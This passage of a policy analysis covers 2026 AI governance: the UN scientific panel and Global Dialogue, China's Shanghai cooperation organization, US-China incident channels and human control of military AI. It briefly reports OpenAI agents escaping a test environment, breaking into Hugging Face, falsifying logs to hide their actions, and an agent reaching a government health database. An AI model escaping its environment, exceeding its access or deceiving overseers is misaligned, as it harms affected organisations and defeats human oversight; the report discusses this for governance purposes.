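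The criticism applies to governments as well as companies. The Chinese regulator and OMB can each decide what counts as socialist or neutral without the agreement of a model's users. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) would give that authority to citizens' assemblies, with members drawn by lot, guaranteed places for minorities and the power to bind regulators. The Chinese Communist Party is very unlikely to let such an assembly overrule it. In a democracy, members could still vote for a model that tells women to leave the jobs to men. Women would then have to rely on the courts, which under Sahoo's plan could check the assembly's decisions against fundamental rights.

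## The United Nations AI process and the Shanghai organization

China and the United States wrote their rules for chatbots without consulting the other countries whose citizens use the same models. The United Nations has since created two bodies meant to give those countries better information and a voice. One, a panel of 40 experts, published its first findings in July 2026. The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first meeting of governments in Geneva that month. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a separate organization proposed by China.

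### Two resolutions and a compact

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American proposal for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. It called on states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries to build and use AI. Each government supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. They gave up little by cooperating, since neither resolution was binding or covered military AI. But UN members still disagree about whether to put safety and rights first, as the American resolution did, or development, as the Chinese one did.

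In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Governments took almost another year to agree on the details, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus as Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Group of 77 (2025), a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, called the talks a "complex and evolving negotiation process".

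By then the United States had a new president. In September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's official launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his country rejected all efforts by international bodies to control or govern AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. As with Spain's reversal on cloning, an election had changed the country's position while its moral traditions stayed much the same. China's deputy foreign minister, by contrast, used the launch to call the resolution a significant step forward (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*).

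### Choosing the 40 experts

Under Resolution 79/325, the panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, invited applications, received more than 2,600, and proposed 40 people. Nearly half of the 40 come from developing regions, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), notes from a meeting on the UN's plans.

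In February 2026, the Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia. The American delegate said that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, although two of the panel's members are American.

The members chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Both had already campaigned for limits on AI. Bengio had signed the Beijing statement on red lines, and Ressa had announced the global call that followed it. A government that opposes such limits could reasonably ask whether the panel is neutral. The panel's main protection against bias is that its members work by consensus, so the two co-chairs cannot put a finding into a report if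 the other 38 members reject it.

### What the panel reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and presented its preliminary report in July. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel's central problem is that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel reports that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of controlling these agents lag behind. It also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

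The panel reports that AI computing power is concentrated in two countries, which explains much of what followed in Geneva. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. The panel concludes that countries are divided by their ability to influence how AI develops, as well as by their access to it.

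Ressa gave delegates an example of what this means for people outside the large markets, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the opening. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. A machine translation into Tigrinya turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and told a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics that the drip contained insecticides. Such errors are plainly dangerous. Developers have less text and fewer customers in Tigrinya than in English.

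The panel made no policy recommendations because the co-chairs thought they would politicize its evidence. Minutes after explaining that recommendations were the governments' job, Bengio told them that the present path was "seriously dangerous" and that they had to correct it. He said this was his own opinion, but a delegate who disliked the advice might still attribute it to the panel.

Shared evidence helps most when governments disagree about facts, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. It cannot determine how much economic growth a country should give up to reduce that risk.

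### Who came to Geneva, and what they asked for

Guterres told the opening session on 6 July that 193 nations were entering the process together, but fewer attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the official figures as more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, gives a count of more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, which probably reflects registrations. Even 163 countries is well above the 102 members that took part in UNESCO's negotiating sessions on its ethics text.

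During six months of consultations before the meeting, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners made more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means acquiring the computers, data, skills and institutions that a country needs to make its own use of AI.

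One explanation is that most UN members are developing countries, while the companies and researchers who write submissions on AI are more likely to come from rich ones. The ranking may therefore reflect wealth more than a difference between officials and everyone else. The ranking also doesn't show that governments consider safety unimportant. A country with no advanced chips has little influence over whether an American company tests its next model, but it can train its own regulators and doctors. Its government might rank capacity first because it can make progress there.

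The Group of 77 (2026) made this argument in a joint statement with China that was delivered by Uruguay. The group described AI as "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for money, technology transfer and permanent training programmes. The South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries could become dependent on foreign systems, including some that companies had trained on the countries' own data.

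These demands resemble those that India made over the ozone layer, but today's developing countries have less to bargain with. Unlike India and China at that time, a country that cannot build an advanced AI system has no way to harm the rich countries by refusing a deal. It can offer data, minerals, customers and a vote in the Assembly. These are worth something, but other countries can usually offer them too.

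This may be why the proposed funding is so modest. Guterres told delegates that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in developing countries' capacity was negligible by comparison. He promised to recommend a Global Fund for AI. Even the Group of 77 spoke only of "innovative voluntary financing options", whereas donors to the Multilateral Fund for ozone agree on a budget every three years.

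The UN's own assistance is scattered. An official in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, counts 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN bodies, of which only 87, or 14%, involve more than one body. Many of the initiatives consist of research or software tools and relatively few offer training, so a ministry that needs trained inspectors may have to search through many reports to find help.

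### The split over human rights

The European Union's delegate told the Dialogue that the EU's approach to AI was "grounded in international human rights law" and centred on individuals and their dignity, rights and freedoms, according to *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. They asked for "full respect for national sovereignty, national circumstances, development priorities and policy space" (meaning a government's room to choose its own policies).

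EJIL: Talk! finds that Australia and Uruguay also referred to human rights law, while Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries that promotes capacity-building did not. It concludes that a global approach based on human rights divides jurisdictions, but counting references to human rights exaggerates their differences. The Group of 77 and China supported transparency, human oversight, respect for international law and safeguards against discrimination, which a human rights lawyer would also want. Many of the same governments had accepted the American resolution of 2024, which repeatedly mentions human rights.

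Uruguay's delegation read out a statement on behalf of the group that did not mention human rights, but referred to human rights law in its own statement. A joint statement by more than 130 governments has to be acceptable to all of them, so a phrase may be missing only because a few members objected. Japan's omission is also weak evidence of a different moral outlook, since Japan is a democracy that has ratified both of the main human rights treaties.

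Supporters of human rights language also come from outside the West. The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that includes Kenya, Ghana and Costa Rica, which also belong to the Group of 77. According to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*, the coalition wanted the UN process to be based on international human rights law and warned about unlawful surveillance and censorship.

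Governments may have different reasons for leaving human rights out of their statements. One might fear that donors will attach political conditions to computers and training, and a promise of unconditional help could satisfy it. Another might use AI to watch its critics and would resist mentioning human rights however much help it received. A third might sincerely believe that the community's needs should come before individual claims. The statements from Geneva do not show which reason applies to which country.

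Nearly everyone supported sovereignty, but they meant different things by it. The EU wants a "sovereign AI ecosystem" with its own computing capacity. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that its ambassador in Geneva described digital sovereignty as a right of countries to act independently. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that American officials had offered allies "real AI sovereignty" in February, based partly on American technology. A joint declaration in favour of sovereignty would be easy to write, but it would not settle which suppliers' chips countries should buy.

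### What the co-chairs counted as agreement

The Dialogue's co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. They published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

| Area | What the co-chairs thought participants agreed on |
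|---|---|
| Opportunities and risks | AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity, not only access |
| Divides | Gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment and cooperation |
| Human rights | Everyone must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life |
| Cooperation | No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone |

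The third item seems to bridge the split over human rights, but its wording is weaker than what the EU wanted. At a preparatory session in May, the EU had called commitments to international law and human rights online the "common minimum base", according to EEAS's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The third item's wording allows an official to consider human rights and then decide that something else matters more. The co-chairs also wrote the summary in their own names, so governments that did not object to it accepted no obligation.

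Agreement was probably most genuine on protecting children. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would prove that a system is safe before children can use it, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person who can help. A Catholic, a Confucian and a secular liberal could each support these rules for their own reasons. They would find it harder to agree on what an AI tutor should tell a 14-year-old about religion or homosexuality, a question the pledge does not mention.

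The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The list of agreements therefore leaves open most of what a treaty would have to settle, including what the rules should apply to, what should come first and who should be in charge.

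### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France, which chaired the Security Council that month, called a meeting on 23 September about the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Earlier meetings had discussed AI more generally, and according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the first to focus on safety risks from these systems, including loss of human control. Two months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

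To justify bringing AI before a body responsible for war and peace, France argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. He asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and a fast way to report incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's compliance.

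Company heads asked for rules that their own government opposed. A common rule would remove the disadvantage they face in the testing trap, where a company that tests for longer loses customers to one that doesn't. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, and they expect to help write the standards.

dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes Kratsios as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He said rapid progress in "superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, was no reason to pause it or create new global structures. He wanted governments to develop their own expertise and cooperate by sharing good practices.

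This does not rule out all cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official opposed global standards in June but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms". It adds that the White House does not want Russia and China to shape global rules. Two days after the Council meeting, the United States and China announced a direct channel for AI incidents.

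China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based system of global governance "as soon as possible", with technical standards and emergency procedures, according to CNews' Russian report *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* ("China tried to seize control of AI from the United States", 2026). He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

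Fu's proposal would have limited China less than it might appear, because a consensus-based system would bind China only to rules it had accepted. Standards and emergency procedures also do not by themselves require a government to let foreign inspectors into its companies' laboratories. China would have gained a say in rules for American companies, which have far more computing power.

Russia only partly sided with China. According to Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at the national level and that any dialogue should take place between governments by consensus. The view that states should decide on controls themselves is close to the American position.

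The positions also do not match the division over human rights. The EU and China disagree about individual rights, but both want the UN to have a larger role in AI. The United States rejects that larger role. Yet at the Geneva Dialogue, the American adviser spoke of using AI in ways that preserve liberty, which is closer to the EU's language than to China's. If moral traditions determined what governments wanted from the UN, we would expect the United States and the EU to agree about its role.

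In 1946 the United States, then the leading nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The United States also leads in AI, but it rejects international control of the technology, which China supports. One reason for the change is that the Baruch Plan let the United States keep its advantage at first, while an AI agreement might restrict American companies immediately, and nobody has asked China to open its laboratories first.

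### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. At the next Shanghai conference, from 17 to 20 July 2026, 29 countries, or 15% of the UN's members, signed the agreement to establish the organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Governments usually have to ratify such an agreement after signing it.

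Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for cooperation on innovation that would help countries build their own capacity and narrow the "intelligence gap" between them. The Group of 77 asked for something similar in Geneva. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, China's planning agency published an action plan covering eight areas, including computing and security. Kazakhstan's president and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended the conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

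No Western country signed the agreement, and few African ones did. The low African membership is awkward because the organization offers to help countries with little AI capacity. Other African governments may be waiting to see what it provides, since they can already download Chinese models without joining.

The United States was recruiting partners at the same time. Its Pax Silica initiative, which began in December 2025, is meant to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare minerals. Ten new partners, including the EU, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026.

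| | UN Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | Co-chairs appointed by the General Assembly's president | China | United States |
| Participants | 163 national delegations | 29 signatories | 24 signatories |
| What it offers | A hearing for every country | Help with building AI capacity | More secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and minerals |
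| Main document | Co-chairs' summary | Founding agreement | Non-binding declaration |

### Inclusion or Chinese influence?

Supporters of China's plans see them as a way to include countries that others have left behind. *China's vision for global AI governance*, from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university, praises the plans for respecting different paths of development. It argues that governance should provide global public goods, meaning benefits open to every country, and should not be used to contain a rival's technology.

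Western experts at a July discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues were more sceptical, saying the new organization was more about appearances than clear commitments. The speakers were anonymous and the organization had barely begun, so this is an early impression. The speakers also observed that China had so far helped other countries mainly by releasing open models, and much less through diplomacy.

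The two readings are compatible. A country can gain influence by giving useful help, as the United States did with its loans to Europe after 1945. The main concern for a member is how dependent it becomes. If a ministry runs an open Chinese model on its own computers, no foreign government can switch it off, whereas a ministry that rents access to an American model can suddenly lose it. But the ministry using the Chinese model also gets whatever the developer trained into it, including the inaccurate answers about Chinese politics that Pan and Xu found. It would still depend on China for better versions, and participants in the July discussion noticed that commercial pressure was making Chinese companies less open.

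Relying on American technology also carries risks. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to leading American models. Kazakhstan seems to be hedging, since it joined Pax Silica in June and sent its president to Shanghai in July.

Some campaigners from developing countries reject both the United States and China as suppliers of AI. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* quotes their complaint that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations dominate global AI systems" and have consolidated neocolonial structures of development. On this view, the Shanghai organization offers developing countries a choice of supplier but little else.

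The agreement's rules on voting and funding will be better evidence of who influences the organization than the speeches. If each member has one vote and several countries pay for the budget, the smaller members could direct the work towards their own needs. If China pays for nearly everything, it will have a lot of influence whatever the voting rules are.

### Universality against substance

In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder. A simple calculation shows how quickly the difficulty grows. Suppose each government has a 99% chance of accepting a proposed rule and decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is then:

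| Governments that must agree | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 29 | 75% |
| 193 | 14% |

Many governments follow a group such as the EU or the Group of 77 rather than deciding independently, which makes agreement more likely. Negotiators can also weaken the rule until nobody objects, as they did with parts of UNESCO's text.

The Assembly can avoid this problem by voting, as it did on the panel's members. The vote worked because the panel could start work without American approval. A vote would achieve much less if the Assembly wanted American companies to test their models in a certain way, since its resolutions do not bind states. The Security Council can adopt binding measures, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

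The value of a universal forum depends on the task. A common definition of an AI incident becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, and no government gives up much by accepting one. A limit on the most advanced systems needs the consent of very few states, and the other members can do little except press those states to agree. They may still influence what counts as acceptable, as former colonies did when they used the Universal Declaration against their rulers. But the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, which excludes the military systems for which international agreement may matter most.

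The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have a harder task than their predecessors, who could describe agreement in their own words. The new co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments themselves agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

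The Group of 77 and the EU could probably accept a text that covers both capacity-building and human rights, as governments did in Vienna in 1993 when they put universal rights and national particularities into the same declaration. But the United States will probably reject any text that gives the UN a real role in setting standards, and the common understandings would then leave out the country with about three-quarters of the computing power that the panel counted. A text mild enough for Washington may give developing countries neither the money nor the influence they asked for in Geneva. The Assembly has authorised no Dialogue after this one, although the panel's mandate lasts three years, so members will also have to decide whether the talks are worth continuing.

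## The United States and China: agreement between rivals on AI risks

The American government does not want the United Nations to set standards for AI, but it has talked to China about the technology on and off since 2023. The two governments have endorsed a few of the same texts. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. They have not agreed on any limit to what their companies may build.

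### Which summit texts each country signed

A series of international AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, as China-US Focus notes. The declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, but it mostly committed the signatories to studying the danger and meeting again. The table covers these summits and a separate one on military AI.

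| Summit | Subject of the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Dangers of the most capable models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI through voluntary projects | Signed | Signed |
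| A Coruña (military), February 2026 | Human responsibility for weapons that use AI | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The Paris summit took place three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and warned them against partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain also refused to sign, but it objected that the text was too vague about global governance and neglected national security. The United States could accept the New Delhi text because the projects in it were voluntary. The American delegation in New Delhi repeated that it rejected global governance of AI.

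China's reasons for not signing the statements issued in Seoul are harder to establish. The national leaders' declaration promised to protect democratic values, which would explain why China did not sign it. But China also did not sign the ministers' statement, which dealt mainly with safety.

Political traditions do not explain these choices well. France and Canada signed the Paris text alongside China, and the United States changed its position because it had a new president.

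### A promise about nuclear weapons

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and announced a channel for consultation on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that the channel might become another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances" unless the two sides chose concrete topics. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and reached no agreement.

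The two governments seem to have had different purposes for the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them largely as a way to stabilise relations, as it had earlier talks on climate change, while the United States wanted to manage particular risks to national security. The choice of officials fits this account. Geopolitechs lists the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America for China, and two technology specialists for the United States.

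In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before their new dialogue. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president.

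Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the Lima promise, because neither can inspect the software that controls the other's missiles. But each has a strong reason of its own to keep it, since a leader who lets a machine launch weapons gives up the chance to stop a war that began with an error. A government is most tempted to automate when it fears a surprise attack on its leaders, which is why the Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system in the 1980s.

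The promise also covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyse radar data and wrongly warn a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president would still control the decision, but nearly all of his information about the supposed attack would come from the AI system.

### Two names for one dialogue

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology competition. Days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

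The first session took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. It was part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

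Bessent and He talk often and can reach their presidents quickly, which the officials in Geneva could not do as easily. But if AI is added to the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could stop the discussion of AI too.

After the Washington summit, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
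|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese account kept "AI". The difference is harmless while the two sides only exchange views. In a treaty, however, a government could argue that a limit on "super intelligence" covered only systems beyond human ability, not the models it already had.

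The two governments also gave different reasons for the dialogue. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman described it as part of a stable relationship between the countries and wanted the UN to remain the main channel for global governance. Stan reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue but repeated the objection to global governance he had made at the UN. An exchange of views suited both governments because neither had to accept the other's idea of where the talks should lead.

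Trump's account of China's position on AI differed from Xi's. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards at the same summit.

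### What an incident channel has to define

Neither account explains what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The White House did not name the agencies that would run the channel, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Officials would have to settle these points before they could use the channel in an emergency.

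The United States and China first need to decide which AI incidents should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's approach, an agent that entered a hospital's network but did no damage might go unreported. Triolo's would cover that case, but might also produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them closely.

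Governments can report only the incidents they know about. Triolo argues that each country first needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff who can assess them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had falsified logs to try to hide what they did. If they had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, the US government could have spent a week denying in good faith that Americans were responsible.

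A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an attack from American servers disables a Chinese power company. Chinese officials first think there is a 30% chance that it was deliberate and a 70% chance that an AI agent went out of control. Suppose too that Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents, and after 30% of deliberate attacks as a cover story. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack was deliberate is:

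(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.72 = 12.5%

The warning has calmed the Chinese officials, although they know it might be a lie. The next table gives the other results, including those for a government that learns of only half its companies' accidents.

| Accidents that Washington learns of and reports | Chance of a deliberate attack, after a warning | Chance of a deliberate attack, after silence |
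|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 20% | 37.5% |

If a channel for reporting accidents usually works but a company misses or conceals one, Chinese officials will be more suspicious of the silence than if the channel had never existed. A channel without domestic reporting rules could therefore make it more likely that one power mistakes an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation, a danger that a speaker describes in a text from Tsinghua CISS.

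The two governments must also keep the channel open when relations are bad. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend copying the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Even so, China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A hotline also depends on both sides being willing to answer, as Moscow was on the one set up with Washington in 1963. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined an American call after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

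### What the leaders reportedly agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for AI cooperation on 10 November 2026, a week before Trump travelled to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

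At the summit on 19 November, Trump told the other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Trump told NBC that day that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The exact words are uncertain, but HuffPost Greece, crediting Reuters, reports nearly the same remark. Asked what "minimum" meant, Trump said he and Xi had not gone into definitions. At the White House the next day, he spoke more positively of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

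These statements are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but accepts a few made with China. But nobody has defined the guardrails, so they do not yet restrict anyone.

Bessent made a more specific claim about military AI, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, so the evidence for a military understanding comes only from the US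 government.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" SI makes, that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

Suppose a commander approves an operation in which drones choose and attack 200 targets. This satisfies the last version, because a human launched the operation, but violates the first, because the drones decided on each attack without a human. Even if the rule required an officer to approve every target, the officer might have to judge 300 recommendations in an hour, which leaves 12 seconds for each. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side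 has explained how the arrangement will work.

The weaker reading of the rule would demand very little of either military. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean a person must approve each shot. China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons at the UN, but defined them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. Both armed forces also want to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that China's military hopes AI will speed up its decisions. He fears commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

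APEC's other members added little. A Chinese official told reporters before the summit that APEC members had reached an important consensus on AI, but gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). According to the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa, the leaders' final text only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions of AI.

The bilateral dialogue did not hold its next session before the summit. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed the session for 27 November, though it is unclear whether it took place. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in a commentary for the Chinese news organisation Caixin that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. China's existing assessment of chatbots is partly political, so a method suited to one country's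 rules would not necessarily help the other.

### Why they have agreed on so little

Political values seem to explain only part of the dispute. China wants models to uphold socialist values, and American officials would not sign a text that endorsed this. But the bilateral talks concern accidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control, which communists and liberals can fear equally. Also, in these talks the Chinese leader asks for safeguards and the American president resists them, so this is not the usual dispute between Chinese control and American freedom. Trump's dislike of "globalist" rules is a political value too, but it extends to rules shared with America's democratic allies.

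Competition explains more. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the September results may be nearly as much as the relationship allows. In the testing trap, the belief that the winner takes everything makes *g*, the advantage from skipping tests, very large, so each government will slow down only if it expects enormous damage.

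The third explanation is that neither side could verify a stronger agreement. The methods for inspecting AI projects are unfinished, and using them would require each side to open secret laboratories to its rival. Distrust is already high: in 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Fudan University describes the charge as one of "distillation", training a model on a stronger model's answers.

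The commitments that the two governments have accepted help to separate the last two explanations. The judgements about cost and checking in this table are rough:

| Commitment | Cost to a country's lead | Can the other side check it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear launches | Very low | Hardly | Both affirmed it in writing |
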